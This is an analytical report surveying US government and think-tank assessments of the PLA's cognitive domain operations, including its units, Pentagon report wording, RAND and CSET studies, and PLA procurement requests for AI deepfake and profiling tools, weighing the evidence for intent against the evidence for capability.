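# US government and think-tank assessments of PLA cognitive domain operations

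## What cognitive domain operations are and who assesses them

Cognitive domain operations (CDO; in Chinese 认知域作战) are operations by which a military tries to influence how an adversary's public, troops and leaders perceive events and make decisions, in peace and war. The term comes from the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of the Chinese Communist Party, whose planners have included the idea in their thinking since at least the mid-2010s. American officials and researchers follow CDO closely because PLA authors expect AI to make these operations far more effective than older propaganda. It is harder to tell how far the PLA has progressed, since much of the public record consists of writing by its officers and scholars.

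### The concept and its neighbours

In its 2024 annual report to Congress, *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China* (better known as the China Military Power Report), the US Department of Defense describes cognitive domain operations (CDO) as a combination of psychological warfare and cyber operations that aims to shape an adversary's behaviour and decisions. A contributor to the newspaper *PLA Daily*, quoted in FORCE magazine's *All in the Mind*, calls the human brain "the main combat space" and recommends working on fear, anxiety and suspicion until the enemy doubts its own decisions. The Jamestown Foundation's *PLA Social Media Warfare and the Cognitive Domain* states that CDO target an adversary's decision-making in wartime and the opinion of a chosen audience in peacetime.

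PLA theorists adopted the term "cognitive domain" from the United States, where a 2001 Department of Defense report on network-centric warfare had listed it alongside the physical and information domains. They first applied it to commanders' decisions in battle, then extended it to whole societies after watching social media fuel protest movements abroad. Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2019) traced that history in *Cognitive Domain Operations*, the article that introduced the term in its title to many English-language readers.

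An older PLA grouping covers much of the same ground. The "three warfares", which the PLA began to develop in the early 2000s, are:

- public opinion warfare, which spreads information to guide opinion and win support at home and abroad;
- psychological warfare, which uses propaganda, deception and coercion to change a target's behaviour;
- legal warfare, which uses domestic and international law to advance China's account of a dispute and undercut an opponent's.

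In *Cognitive Domain Operations Against Vietnam Hint at Broader Ambitions*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith (2024) describe cognitive domain operations (CDO) as a technologically driven update of the three warfares. CDO differs from the older concept mostly in its use of social media, large data sets and AI, and there is no sharp line between the two.

A crisis over Taiwan's fuel supply illustrates the distinctions. Taiwan imports almost all of its energy, and *China-Taiwan Update, September 1, 2026* (Institute for the Study of War, 2026) describes two recent attempts to exploit this dependence. In March 2026, a Chinese disinformation campaign on social media spread claims that gas shortages and blackouts were coming and promoted "peaceful unification" as the remedy. In July, suspected Chinese hackers targeted at least seven Taiwanese energy companies.

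Suppose Beijing went further and prepared a blockade. State television might air Taiwanese opposition politicians who blame their own government for the shortage, which would be ordinary propaganda. Malay Mail's *Chinese state media amplify Taiwan opposition voices to undermine DPP government* (2026) documents this practice. A Chinese ministry might use legal warfare and declare the blockade a lawful customs inspection. Hackers might launch a cyberattack on a utility and cut the power. A cognitive domain operation would use such acts together to get particular people to make a decision the planners want. For example, analysts might pick out the families of reservists in one city. Within an hour of a real power cut, accounts posing as neighbours would tell those families that the local hospital is failing. The planners would judge the result by how many reservists stayed home. The power cut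 would be part of the operation only because someone chose it for its effect on what people believe.

Some writers define the idea much more broadly. *Taiwan's Multidomain Cognitive War*, an article from the US Marine Corps University, notes that cognitive warfare has no commonly accepted definition and includes purges, repression, academic infiltration and "neurocognitive weapons" in the term. Under a definition that broad, almost anything the Chinese state does counts as proof of the capability. At an event with the think tank CSIS, a US Department of Defense official described the PLA's concept more plainly as "what we would think of as information or influence operations".

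### The work the PLA expects of AI

CDO is part of the PLA's larger forecast of "intelligentized warfare", the form of war it expects once militaries use AI throughout. This stage follows mechanization and "informatization" (the spread of networks and digital communications), and the PLA's published goal for 2027 is to speed up all three together. In its plans for fighting the United States, the PLA wants to use AI to sift large amounts of data, find weak points in the American operational system and help commanders strike them. CDO applies much the same reasoning to people, treating a frightened or divided audience as a weak point to attack with messages.

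PLA authors assign AI three jobs in cognitive domain operations: sorting an audience by its beliefs, mood and likely response (profiling); producing text, images, audio and video to suit each group; and running the accounts that spread the material. All three appear in the Chinese articles that Beauchamp-Mustafaga collected. In 2018 engineers at a PLA psychological warfare unit asked for better language processing, synthetic voices and analysis of internet users' sentiments. In 2019 authors from the same unit urged the PLA to replace hand-run false identities with software that would write posts and choose when and how to publish them.

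These jobs differ in difficulty. Anyone with a current language model can produce fluent posts in Taiwanese Mandarin. In 2017, a PLA graduate student still had to write out rules of vocabulary and sentence structure by hand to do this. Profiling depends on access to data about real people. Account networks have to survive platforms' efforts to find and delete them, and better prose helps only a little with that.

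### The PLA units behind the work

Engineers from Base 311, also known as Unit 61716, wrote those articles. The PLA formed the base in October 2005, according to *戰略支援部隊組織重組之評析*, a study of the PLA's reorganisation by INDSR, a Taiwanese defence institute. Its full name was the General Political Department's base for public opinion, psychological and legal warfare, known together as the three warfares. The South China Morning Post reported in *Strategic Support Force* that the base is headquartered in Fujian, the province facing Taiwan, and focuses mainly on Taiwan.

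At the end of 2015 the PLA created the Strategic Support Force to bring together its space, cyber, electronic and psychological warfare units. In early 2017 the Global Taiwan Institute's *The Role of PLA Base 311 in Political Warfare against Taiwan* could cite only personnel transfers as signs that Base 311 had joined the new force. By 2019 Beauchamp-Mustafaga placed the base there without reservation and called the base the PLA's leading psychological warfare unit. On 19 April 2024 Beijing dissolved the Strategic Support Force. Its cyber branch, the Network Systems Department, became the Cyberspace Force and now answers directly to the Central Military Commission, the body through which Xi Jinping commands the PLA.

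Accounts differ on whether Base 311 joined the Cyberspace Force. China Brief's *Planned Obsolescence* (2024), published shortly after the announcement, calls this an "open question" because the base had little in common with the cyber and electronic warfare units around it and came from a different parent department. Two months later, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith listed the base under the Cyberspace Force. The Pentagon's *Military and Security Developments Involving the People's Republic of China 2025* (2025) says the force retains responsibility for psychological and influence operations. Costello's *The Cyberspace Force* (2025) reaches a compatible conclusion from thousands of recruitment notices, procurement documents and other open sources. It places psychological warfare in a new Cyberspace Operations Base within the force, alongside hacking and electronic warfare.

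The Cyberspace Force account is better supported. Several kinds of source support it, and those who doubt it don't name another organization that the base might belong to. The account is still partly inference, because the Pentagon and Costello place the mission in the Cyberspace Force but not the unit itself. Costello also gives unit numbers for the new base's hacking, electronic warfare and research arms, but not for its psychological arm.

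Analysts also disagree about how much this unit does. In *A Disturbance in the Force* (2024), Dahm argues that Western assessments probably overstate the Strategic Support Force's leading role in psychological operations. Dahm finds that Base 311 works exclusively on Taiwan and that very little evidence ties the force to such operations against the United States or its allies. Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith point out that the base's researchers have also written about Vietnam, Japan and the Philippines. Dahm's caution is still justified, because those articles show interest in other countries but not operations against them.

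The PLA does not work alone. Taiwan's National Security Bureau describes a joint effort by the party, government, military and private companies, the Taipei Times (2026) reported. The Jamestown Foundation's *Taiwan Bounty* reports that when police in Guangzhou offered a reward for 20 current and former members of a Taiwanese military command, state media circulated the members' photographs and identity numbers within minutes. In that case, the police and the press put legal and psychological pressure on soldiers. A fake account on a Taiwanese forum may likewise belong to any of these bodies or to a contractor.

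### The assessors

Six institutions produced most of the American assessments discussed here, and they differ in their funding, audience and access to information.

**The Pentagon** writes for Congress, which has required the report by law since 2000 in both classified and unclassified form. The department can draw on secret intelligence, but the public version gives its conclusions, often qualified with "probably", and seldom the evidence. The department also depends on Congress for its budget, which gives it some reason to stress a rival's strength.

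**The China Aerospace Studies Institute** is part of the Department of the Air Force, which funds it. It helps American officers and the public understand Chinese military writing, including a text on cognitive domain operations from the PLA's Academy of Military Sciences.

**RAND** is a nonprofit research institution that earns most of its income from US government agencies, including the Pentagon. Some of its staff do classified work, but its public studies of cognitive domain operations rely on open Chinese sources.

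**The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET)** at Georgetown University began in 2019 with philanthropic money. It writes for policymakers and specialises in Chinese-language technical and purchasing records.

**The Jamestown Foundation**, a Washington nonprofit, publishes *China Brief*, in which outside specialists write short articles from open sources for other specialists and officials.

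**The Hudson Institute** is a conservative think tank in Washington. It relies largely on private donors and addresses policymakers, often with recommendations.

Agreement among these bodies carries less weight than their number suggests, because a claim repeated by three institutions can still rest on one reading of one Chinese text. Beauchamp-Mustafaga edited *China Brief*, works at RAND and wrote or co-wrote two of the articles cited above. The 2024 article cites the Pentagon's definition of CDO and earlier RAND studies.

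### Intent, capability and the evidence for each

Intent is what a military says it wants to do, while capability is what it has the trained units, tools and record to do. The two are easy to confuse in statements such as the US Department of Defense's judgement that the PLA "probably intends to use CDO as an asymmetric capability". That judgement is about intent, and it could be true even if the PLA had no working tools.

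The kinds of evidence in this field differ widely in how much they help answer each of the two questions. The table ranks them by how much each can establish about capability, strongest first.

| Evidence | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Attributed operations | Somebody carried out the work; if the trail reaches a PLA unit, that unit can do it | Whether the audience changed its mind |
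| Exercises | Units practise the task together | Performance against a real foreign public |
| Contracts | A supplier has agreed to provide a tool | Delivery, quality and use |
| Procurement requests | A unit wants a tool and can specify it | Whether anyone supplied it |
| Doctrine | Commanders have told the force to prepare for the task | Whether the force can perform it |
| Restricted journals (for PLA readers only) | Specialists discuss the task and its problems among themselves | Whether commanders share their view |
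| Textbooks | Officers learn the idea | Whether units apply it |
| Newspaper essays | Editors find the idea acceptable in print | Nearly everything else |

Doctrine becomes the best evidence when the question is intent, but outsiders rarely have access to it. The PLA's highest-level strategic guidelines are not public, as the US Department of War notes, so analysts reconstruct official thinking from journals, textbooks and newspapers. Complaints in these sources deserve particular attention because an admission of weakness is more believable than a boast. The Base 311 engineers, for example, wrote in 2018 that the PLA had done "little research" on the technology and equipment for CDO on mainstream social networks. However, engineers who want a budget also have reason to describe a gap.

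A 2022 master's thesis shows how an assessment can treat evidence of intent as evidence of capability. Its author, at the Strategic Support Force's Information Engineering University, translated part of a Vietnamese book on military culture, partly to help the PLA "better conduct cognitive domain operations against Vietnam". Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith call the thesis "unusually authoritative", and they conclude from it and similar research that the PLA can conduct CDO almost anywhere. The thesis shows that a PLA school accepted such operations as a reason for translating a book, but it identifies no unit, tool or operation aimed at Vietnam. Other theses from the same university, which they also cite, report a shortage of foreign text for training translation software, and one from 2021 warned that machine translations of Japanese military texts needed human correction before use. Language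 models have since greatly reduced these problems for everyone, including the PLA, but that does not show that the PLA has trained units conducting such operations.

Even when operations are attributed, counts of fake accounts measure activity, which is not enough to establish PLA capability. Taiwan's National Security Bureau counted 45,590 fake accounts in 2025, up from 28,216 the year before, in a report that the Taipei Times covered. To infer PLA capability from these figures, an analyst would have to know which accounts the PLA ran and what their readers then believed or did.

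## The Pentagon, Air Force and Hudson accounts of a growing capability

The Pentagon, the China Aerospace Studies Institute and three writers associated with the Hudson Institute all treat Chinese psychological pressure on adversaries as a growing threat. In the strongest version of their case, PLA researchers have wanted tools for CDO since at least 2011, but complained for years that the PLA had too few people who knew foreign languages and cultures well enough to write convincing material. Generative AI supplies much of that skill. The PLA also has a force assigned to psychological operations, and Chinese hackers have already broken into the networks that run American infrastructure. The three sources are more confident in some of these claims than others, and the verbs in the Pentagon's annual China Military Power Reports are a good guide to how confident they are.

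### From "is exploring" to "probably intends"

In the 2021 edition, the Pentagon listed "cognitive control operations" among the concepts the PLA was exploring for intelligentized warfare, along with drone swarms and AI-based combat in space.

DefenseScoop's *Pentagon report warns that China may wield AI to enhance cognitive domain* (2022) recounts how the 2022 edition connected CDO to AI in more detail. The Pentagon reported that PLA researchers saw AI and big data as "key to creating profound advancements in CDO". It said these researchers had called on the PLA since at least 2019 to improve its data analysis, language processing and deep learning, so that it could make deepfakes, spread propaganda and analyse the sentiments of internet users. The list closely resembles what Base 311's engineers asked for in print in 2018 and 2019, so the Pentagon may have been reading the same articles.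 The calls for improvement also imply that the PLA was not yet good at these things.

In the 2024 edition of its report, the US Department of Defense writes that the PLA "is researching and developing" what it believes to be the next stage of psychological warfare. The goal is "mind dominance", which means using information to sway public opinion and so change a country's social system. The department thinks the PLA wants this mainly to create favourable conditions and to reduce civilian and military resistance to its actions.

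The department writes that the PLA "probably intends" to use such operations to deter the United States or another country from joining a conflict, or offensively to polarize a society. In support, it cites PLA articles that call subduing an enemy without fighting the highest form of war, and PLA documents that count psychological pressure and fear as part of deterrence. These are good sources for intent, but they are general statements of military philosophy, and a PLA author could have written most of them before deepfakes existed.

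The department bases its account of AI almost entirely on the writings of PLA researchers. In 2011, researchers at the National University of Defense Technology proposed imitating the voices of foreign political and military leaders to mislead an adversary's decision-makers. In 2018, PLA researchers found that the PLA needed better deep learning and language processing before it could spread such material online. In 2023, PLA publications argued that large language models would make synthetic media more efficient to produce. The department also mentions the shortage of staff with foreign-language skills and cultural understanding, and calls generative AI "a potential technical solution" to it.

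This is the best part of the Pentagon's argument. The department identifies a particular bottleneck, cites Chinese military researchers complaining about it, and names a technology that plainly eases it. The point is stronger now because language models have improved so much since 2024. However, it does not show that the PLA has used the technology this way. The department notes that Baidu, Alibaba and Huawei are developing generative AI, and elsewhere describes how the PLA uses competitions and public purchasing platforms to get access to civilian AI. Its examples of that access are unmanned vehicles, image and object recognition, and decision support, none of which is a tool for influencing an audience.

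A later passage on information operations suggests a more advanced capability, but the only training it describes is in cyber operations and jamming. The department says that the PLA "continues to expand the scope and frequency" of information operations in its exercises, and that the psychological warfare mission of the former Strategic Support Force is "not bound by geographic constraints". It uses "information operations" to cover cyber, electronic and psychological warfare together, and gives no example of a unit practising how to influence foreign public opinion.

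The edition also gives differing accounts of who conducts psychological operations. Its section on special forces assigns them to "elements in the PLA Political Department System", where Base 311 originated, while its passage on power projection attributes psychological warfare to the former Strategic Support Force.

The table sets out how firmly the department words its main claims in the 2024 edition and what it offers in support.

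| Claim in the 2024 edition | Wording | Source the department names |
|---|---|---|
| Neuroscience and psychology as weapons against adversaries | "is exploring" | None |
| A new stage of psychological warfare | "is researching and developing" | None |
| CDO to deter intervention or polarize a society | "probably intends" | Unnamed PLA articles and documents on CDO and deterrence |
| Language models to improve synthetic media | "can enhance" | PLA publications of 2023 |
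| Cyberspace Force support for operations worldwide | "probably provides key capabilities" | None |
| A deepfake made in 2020 to mislead Americans | "had reportedly created" | None |

The department does not write anywhere in the table that the PLA "has used" CDO. It comes closest with the 2020 deepfake, but does not state that the PLA released it. It uses "almost certainly" only for a disinformation campaign by state media and anonymous social media accounts, and it does not attribute that campaign to the PLA.

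Press coverage of the edition was less careful about these differences. Defense One's *Pentagon’s annual China-power report notes nuclear, influence threats—but also corruption* (2024) opens by grouping influence operations with missiles and nuclear weapons as fields in which China "is rapidly advancing". The Pentagon gives counts and ranges for missiles and warheads but no comparable measure of progress for influence operations.

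### "Neurocognitive warfare"

The most alarming statement in the 2024 edition is that the PLA "is exploring a range of 'neurocognitive warfare' capabilities" that use neuroscience and psychology against adversaries. It appears outside the two passages just described, in a single sentence at the end of a paragraph on biotechnology, within a longer account of how China shares technology between civilian and military bodies.

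The rest of that paragraph describes ordinary brain research with possible military uses. The China Brain Project, a national programme running from 2016 to 2030, studies cognition and neural pathways. It includes work on brain-computer interfaces, devices implanted in the brain or worn on the head that let a person and a computer exchange information. PLA scientists have looked into using brain research to make soldiers more mentally agile, safer and more aware of their surroundings. All of this would help China's own troops, but the Pentagon names no device, laboratory or experiment for the hostile use.

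The Washington Times (2025) noted that the Pentagon had used the phrase "without elaborating". It identified only one other official disclosure on Chinese cognitive warfare, a brief Commerce Department notice from 2021. The article presented emotion detection as a way to influence enemy morale and control civilian populations, although the Pentagon had mentioned it only as a commercial use of skull-worn devices.

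The following month the newspaper's Bill Gertz wrote, in a story that the blog Station HYPO reposted, that Chinese cognitive warfare "involves an array of weaponry" that includes "brain control" arms. The Pentagon's report had said "is exploring" seven months earlier, but Gertz's wording suggests that China already possessed the weapons. By the newspaper's own count in June, no new official evidence had come out in between. The only public support for the claim is one sentence, though the exploration may well be real and the classified version of the Pentagon's report may say more about it.

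### The 2025 edition

The Pentagon, by then renamed the Department of War, published its next edition on 23 December 2025. The department uses the phrase "cognitive domain operations" once in that edition, calling them a key component of Beijing's pressure on Taiwan. It notes separately that language models can help tailor synthetic content.

The drop from several pages on CDO in 2024 is weak evidence of a change in the department's view, because the whole 2025 edition is less than half as long as its predecessor. Erickson (2025), in *Department of War Just Released 2025 China Military Power Report*, explains that the edition reviews new developments concisely instead of "rehashing" earlier analysis, so the department may have left out judgements that it had not changed. The edition also takes a different tone towards Beijing, with a preface that describes relations as the strongest in many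 years, and this may have affected its coverage of CDO.

The department writes that China, after watching Russia's war in Ukraine, "almost certainly has recognized" that it must control the narrative in a conflict, and that it "seeks to develop methods" to carry out information warfare better. The department is confident about what Chinese leaders have learned, but it describes the capability as something they are still seeking.

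The department cites Volt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking campaign that "burrowed into U.S. critical infrastructure", and judges that China can disrupt an American natural gas pipeline for days or weeks. In a war, it says, China would probably aim such attacks at "inducing societal panic", slowing American decisions and weakening public support for involvement.

This is the strongest support for the view that the capability is growing. The Pentagon defines CDO as a combination of psychological and cyber operations, and there is a public record of cyber intrusions. An operation that cuts off people's heating does not depend on fluent posts or convincing deepfakes. But nobody has shown that it would have the intended psychological effect. A population that loses its gas supply might demand that its government stay out of the war, or that it retaliate. The Pentagon writes only that China "would likely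 seek" the first reaction.

The last two editions both appeared in December, so a 2026 edition on the same schedule would be due in December 2026.

### What Congress asked for

In the report accompanying its version of the annual defence authorisation bill for fiscal 2026, the Senate Armed Services Committee asked for a clearer account of cognitive warfare, mainly of the American side. The committee approved the bill by 26 votes to 1 on 9 July 2025 and filed the report six days later, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2026 NDAA*.

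In passages quoted by Station HYPO, the committee describes China as "actively engaged in developing" new forms of warfare with a strong emphasis on CDO. It also complains that American officials frequently conflate information warfare, information operations, cyberwarfare, cognitive warfare and influence operations, which it says "contributes to a lack of strategic clarity". It directed the defence secretary to define cognitive warfare, relate the definition to existing doctrine and assess which Pentagon organisations are responsible for waging it. The answer was due before 31 March 2026, if the request survived into the final law.

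It is unclear whether Congress received that answer. SamSearch's *Department of War Establishes Framework for Cognitive Warfare Practices*, a short item on a contracting news site, states that the final act requires the department to define cognitive warfare. The item is weak evidence of what the act says, and requiring a definition is narrower than what the committee requested. In June 2026, two months after the deadline, Small Wars Journal (2026) still cited the committee's criticism and took it to mean that the Pentagon "currently lacks" both the clarity and the operational capability for an effective campaign of its own.

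The committee's report is poor evidence that China is ahead, though advocates of more American spending use it that way. Its quoted statements about China closely follow what the Pentagon had already published, and its criticism concerns American definitions and organisation. That criticism also raises a problem for the Pentagon's view of China, because a department that has not settled on a definition of cognitive warfare will struggle to measure whether another country's capability is growing.

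### The Air Force's China institute

The China Aerospace Studies Institute has moved from explaining the concept to describing its use. In a 2023 paper, it set out eight features of CDO from an article from a PLA academy. The paper contains less outside interpretation than the Pentagon's summaries, but it is evidence only of the views in that article.

By January 2025 the institute was describing operations already under way. If that is right, there is much less doubt about the PLA's intent. Only weeks earlier, however, the Pentagon had written that the PLA "probably intends" to conduct the same operations. The two bodies may have counted different things. If the institute included propaganda by the party, state media and contractors, it would have found plenty of current activity, whereas there is far less public material on the PLA alone. An institute's researchers can also make firm claims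 more readily than officials drafting an annual report to Congress, which may explain part of the difference.

The institute's newest evidence, a 113-page primer on PLA aerospace power described in the Washington Times (2026), covers a year in which the PLA expanded its services and its specialist forces for space, cyber and information warfare. The institute writes that the restructuring is "explicitly intended to improve" the PLA's ability to fight jointly and conduct "informationized warfare", from Taiwan to the Indian Ocean. Reorganising a force costs money and disrupts careers, so it is better evidence of commitment than an essay. But informationized warfare includes networks, sensors and command systems as well as propaganda, and the institute does not say in this statement how much of the expansion went to personnel who work on persuasion.

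### The Hudson writers

Koichiro Takagi, a Japanese military officer who was a visiting fellow at Hudson, made the boldest claim of the group in *New Tech, New Concepts* (2022), arguing that China plans to bring Taiwan under its control by influencing human cognition, without a conventional war. In this account, Chinese theorists want to use AI to act directly on the will of an adversary's leaders and citizens. If they succeeded, Taiwan's military defences would hardly matter, because its leaders would already have decided not to fight.

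The PLA articles that praise victory without fighting fit this reading well, but the Pentagon's account of Chinese preparations fits it less well. In the 2025 edition, the US Department of War says the PLA is refining options to take Taiwan "by brute force": an amphibious invasion, a bombardment and possibly a blockade. In 2024 the PLA practised parts of these options in large exercises around the island. The department also finds that Beijing wants to compel unification through constant pressure and inducements, so it does not regard invasion as Beijing's only plan. Still, a government confident of winning through cognitive operations alone would have less need to build and rehearse so much else. The evidence better supports a more modest version of Takagi's claim, in which Beijing would prefer to win this way but is preparing in case it cannot. Takagi reassessed the argument in 2026.

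John Lee and Lavina Lee's 2025 report for Hudson connects China's nuclear forces with psychological pressure. A larger arsenal can influence what American and allied leaders are willing to risk even if China never fires a missile, and Beijing can add to the effect through the way it displays and talks about its weapons.

Much in the Pentagon's recent editions supports this argument. The department estimates that China had a little over 600 nuclear warheads in 2024 and will have more than 1,000 by 2030. It judges that Beijing "probably increasingly seeks" to use nuclear deterrence to keep other countries out of a conventional war. In September 2024 the PLA fired an unarmed intercontinental missile about 11,000 kilometres into the Pacific, the first such launch since 1980. Beijing notified the United States, France, Britain, Australia and New Zealand in advance, but not Japan or the Philippines,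 the two American allies closest to Taiwan. The department writes that the PLA regards such launches as an option for deterrence during a crisis.

Among the means of pressure in these accounts, nuclear weapons are the capability least in doubt, because the missiles exist and outsiders can observe their flights. But counting nuclear threats as cognitive operations makes the concept very broad, since all deterrence tries to influence an opponent's thinking, and governments practised it for decades before anyone wrote about CDO. If nuclear threats count, China already has a formidable cognitive capability, and almost none of it comes from AI. The claim that AI has given the PLA a new power to profile foreign audiences and change their decisions therefore needs other evidence.

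## What RAND, China Brief and CSET find in PLA writings and purchases

Researchers at RAND and CSET, and outside specialists writing for *China Brief*, have looked for such evidence in what PLA officers publish and what PLA units try to buy. They document a great deal of interest and some spending, but mostly acknowledge that they know much less about whether the tools work.

### A concept with American roots

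For the 2019 article in *China Brief*, Beauchamp-Mustafaga compared PLA journals, books and newspaper articles from 2005 onwards with US military documents. The PLA had borrowed more than the term "cognitive domain" from the United States. Many early Chinese writings seem to draw on a single 2005 Chinese book about American operations. Chinese leaders also believed that Washington had used social media to foment revolutions such as the Arab Spring. One PLA article wrongly claimed that a 2016 US Army manual focused on the cognitive domain, apparently because the article relied on other PLA writers.

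This borrowing makes PLA texts harder to interpret. When an officer describes an American programme, real or imagined, and urges the PLA to match it, the text shows concern about a rival but little about what the PLA can do.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga judged in 2019 that the PLA was "very likely in the early stages" of developing the capability, because its writers used terms inconsistently and complained about their own shortcomings. The field was so loosely defined that in 2018 researchers at the PLA's National University of Defense Technology put psychological measurement, subliminal messages and microwaves that cause hallucinations into one framework for CDO. Elsewhere in the article, Beauchamp-Mustafaga more confidently took the Base 311 engineers' wish list and a series of patents as clear signs that the PLA was developing technology and training people to manipulate foreign social media.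 This evidence supports the claim about technology better than the claim about training.

In 2023, China Brief covered PLA writing on "social media warfare", which treats platforms as places to fight as well as channels for propaganda. Beauchamp-Mustafaga (2024) told a congressional commission that the PLA's strategy for online influence operations was evolving to include new technologies. In June 2024, Beauchamp-Mustafaga and Smith found that PLA translation research served several purposes, including cooperation with the Russian military and following American policy debates online, so a better PLA translation tool is not necessarily a tool for CDO.

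The Jamestown Foundation's *PRC's Adaptation of Open Source LLM for Military and Security Purposes* makes the bolder claim that military AI "is also being applied extensively" to cognitive and psychological warfare. Its evidence is three earlier *China Brief* articles, from 2019, 2023 and 2024, all of which Beauchamp-Mustafaga wrote or co-wrote. Those articles document research and interest in far more detail than use, so they offer little support for the word "extensively".

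### How RAND tested the PLA's interest

*Chinese Next-Generation Psychological Warfare* (Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2023) tries to assess how much of this writing the PLA takes seriously. The Pentagon's Office of Net Assessment sponsored the study. RAND published it on 1 June 2023, according to The Cipher Brief's *China's Information Operations Are Heating Up*, but the research ended in December 2021, almost a year before ChatGPT was released.

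The sources were Chinese military books, journal articles, press reports and patents. Beauchamp-Mustafaga favoured authors with relevant posts, expertise and state funding, and left out an article on AI and psychological warfare by a scholar at Beijing Forestry University.

PLA authors discuss three groups of technologies:

- computing, especially the analysis of very large data sets;
- brain science, especially brain imaging;
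- older proposals such as sonic weapons, lasers, holograms and subliminal messages.

Beauchamp-Mustafaga thought "cognitive modelling", which combines computing with brain science, might most deserve watching. Software would represent how a particular person takes in information and forms attitudes. Planners would test messages on the model, send the most promising ones and compare the target's reaction with the prediction. PLA researchers acknowledge that they can collect the necessary data more easily from their own soldiers. A model built on Chinese soldiers could badly mispredict an American commander's reaction, and Beauchamp-Mustafaga found no PLA author who addressed that risk.

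The report then applies five tests of whether interest in such ideas has gone beyond the page.

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Reported use | Lasers pointed at American and Australian aircrews, with an unclear psychological purpose; manipulation of social media |
| Research by Base 311 | Articles on virtual reality, big data and collecting social media posts; profiles of three foreign officials |
| Patents | Mostly psychological defence or older equipment such as leaflets and aircraft |
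| State funding | Several grants, including a 2012–14 project on subliminal messages that seems to have aimed at PLA soldiers' own loyalty |
| Training and exercises | Too little information to help |

Results are limited for most of the newer technologies. One Base 311 researcher published the three profiles in 2017 and 2018, covering India's defence minister, its foreign secretary and Britain's foreign secretary. Journal articles about public figures are far less advanced than software that can profile the reservists of a Taiwanese city. A science commission under the Central Military Commission funded both one researcher's work on a "psycho-virus" and an article that criticised the same researcher's earlier work as poor.

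Social media manipulation is the best-supported capability in the report, but the report hardly examines it. Beauchamp-Mustafaga wrote of "immense evidence" that the PLA, and Base 311 in particular, leads Chinese efforts in this area, but cited two earlier studies and went no further, because the practice belongs mainly to public opinion warfare.

For most of the other technologies, Beauchamp-Mustafaga found "little concrete evidence" of investment or deployment and thought much of the literature read "as much as internal marketing pitch as serious research". In 2015, for example, an officer arguing for spending on biotechnology claimed that missiles had reached their limits, even though the PLA was developing a better missile at the time.

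Beauchamp-Mustafaga warned that no single source was authoritative. Together the sources show the broad outline of PLA thinking, but not whether the most ambitious authors represent the mainstream or are outliers competing for money. The report does not verify that the technologies would work, and it would not include secret programmes. Beauchamp-Mustafaga concluded that most of these capabilities would probably not change Chinese behaviour much, even if the PLA acquired them, but worried more that Chinese leaders might wrongly believe they could predict or steer an opponent's decisions, and so take greater risks in a crisis.

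### A restricted plan for Taipei

*Total War on Taipei* (Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga, 2026) analyses an article from the March 2025 issue of *Military Art*, a journal that the Central Military Commission oversees and that circulates only in restricted military channels. The article's authors include two researchers at the Academy of Military Sciences and an instructor from a college of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. They propose "all-domain megacity incapacitation warfare", a way to make a large city submit without occupying all of it. They never name Taipei, but Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga infer that it is the target from references to intervention by a "strong enemy", meaning the United States, and to China's legal claim.

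The plan has three parts. A blockade would cut off supplies and information. Drones, long-range artillery and special forces would kill commanders and disable runways, substations and sewage plants, while sparing power stations and reservoirs that would be hard to rebuild. A cognitive attack would use deepfakes and algorithms that select what people see to place soldiers and civilians in separate "information bubbles" and persuade both to stop resisting.

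This article, written for colleagues, is much better evidence of intent than a newspaper essay. It also treats cognitive effects as equal in importance to firepower. In 2016 another researcher at the same academy worried in *PLA Daily* that political work, which includes psychological warfare, might have no real role in a modern war, but at least some planners now give it a leading role.

It is only one proposal, and Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga state that it is "not yet doctrine". The PLA would also jam and attack Taipei's social media services while using social media to reach the city's residents, so the attacks could block its own messages. Planners could avoid this by sending the messages first or leaving some channels open, but Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga describe neither. They also do not explain how the plan's "information munitions", supposedly hidden in online videos and images,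 would work.

China has also not yet shown that it can coordinate its civilian and military bodies as the plan requires. Wang and Beauchamp-Mustafaga suggest watching for two signs that the wider PLA has adopted the idea: exercises focused on Taiwan that use it, and continued investment in the tools it calls for.

### What PLA units ask suppliers for

CSET has done the most systematic public work on PLA procurement. An early study, *Harnessed Lightning* (2021) by Fedasiuk, Melot and Murphy, found 343 AI contracts among more than 66,000 procurement records from 2020, or about one in 200. Contracts are stronger evidence than requests, but the PLA signed these before today's language models existed, so the study is dated.

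Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related procurement requests that the PLA published from January 2023 to December 2024. They used keywords and a language model to select the requests from a larger collection and translate them, then read a large subset themselves and checked the Chinese originals. Their broad definition of "AI-related" includes data storage, robots and smart manufacturing, so the total is not a count of AI weapons.

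The study gives no figure for cognitive tools. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count requests by task because some notices give too little detail and others cover several tasks. Their conclusions still refer to a "preponderance" of requests for deepfake systems and cognitive targeting, which readers cannot verify without a count. The section on CDO describes only about seven requests individually. These examples are also hard to check because the notices have gone offline and CSET withholds references to them as sensitive, though it invites questions about its sources.

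The most detailed example is a request for an "intelligent deepfake system". The PLA wanted software that would gather video, audio, images and text in at least ten languages from open sources and organise them into a "fake sample library". Users would search the library by keyword or by describing an object or action. They could then replace the face or head of a person in a video with one from the library, or generate a whole scene with pictures and voices.

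This request is for generating fakes, and Probasco and colleagues think such a library would help the PLA do so quickly in a future conflict. The ten languages suggest a foreign audience. But the library could conceivably serve defence too, because engineers need large numbers of fakes to train software that detects them. In a separate notice, the PLA sought four detection models and three data sets for testing them.

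CSET's account of the first request does not identify the unit, the price, the intended targets or the winning bidder. It also does not show whether a company delivered the system, whether the system's fakes would convince a native speaker, or whether the PLA has ever released any of them.

Other requests come closer to the profiling that PLA authors want from AI. One was for a system based on a language model to collect "cognitive domain information" from across the internet and analyse potential targets in depth. Another was for a platform to map online communities and simulate how information and opinions spread through them. Its specifications mention "social circle topology", meaning who is connected to whom. None of the requests described individually in the CDO section is for the software Base 311 authors called for in 2019, which would write posts and choose when and how to publish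 them. The PLA may buy such software secretly, build it itself or leave the work to others.

Some of the tools are for use inside China. One procurement notice covered portable deepfake systems for Tibet. Another listed such systems with translation loudspeakers and public-address drones, a combination that seems better suited to crowd control than to a campaign against Taiwan.

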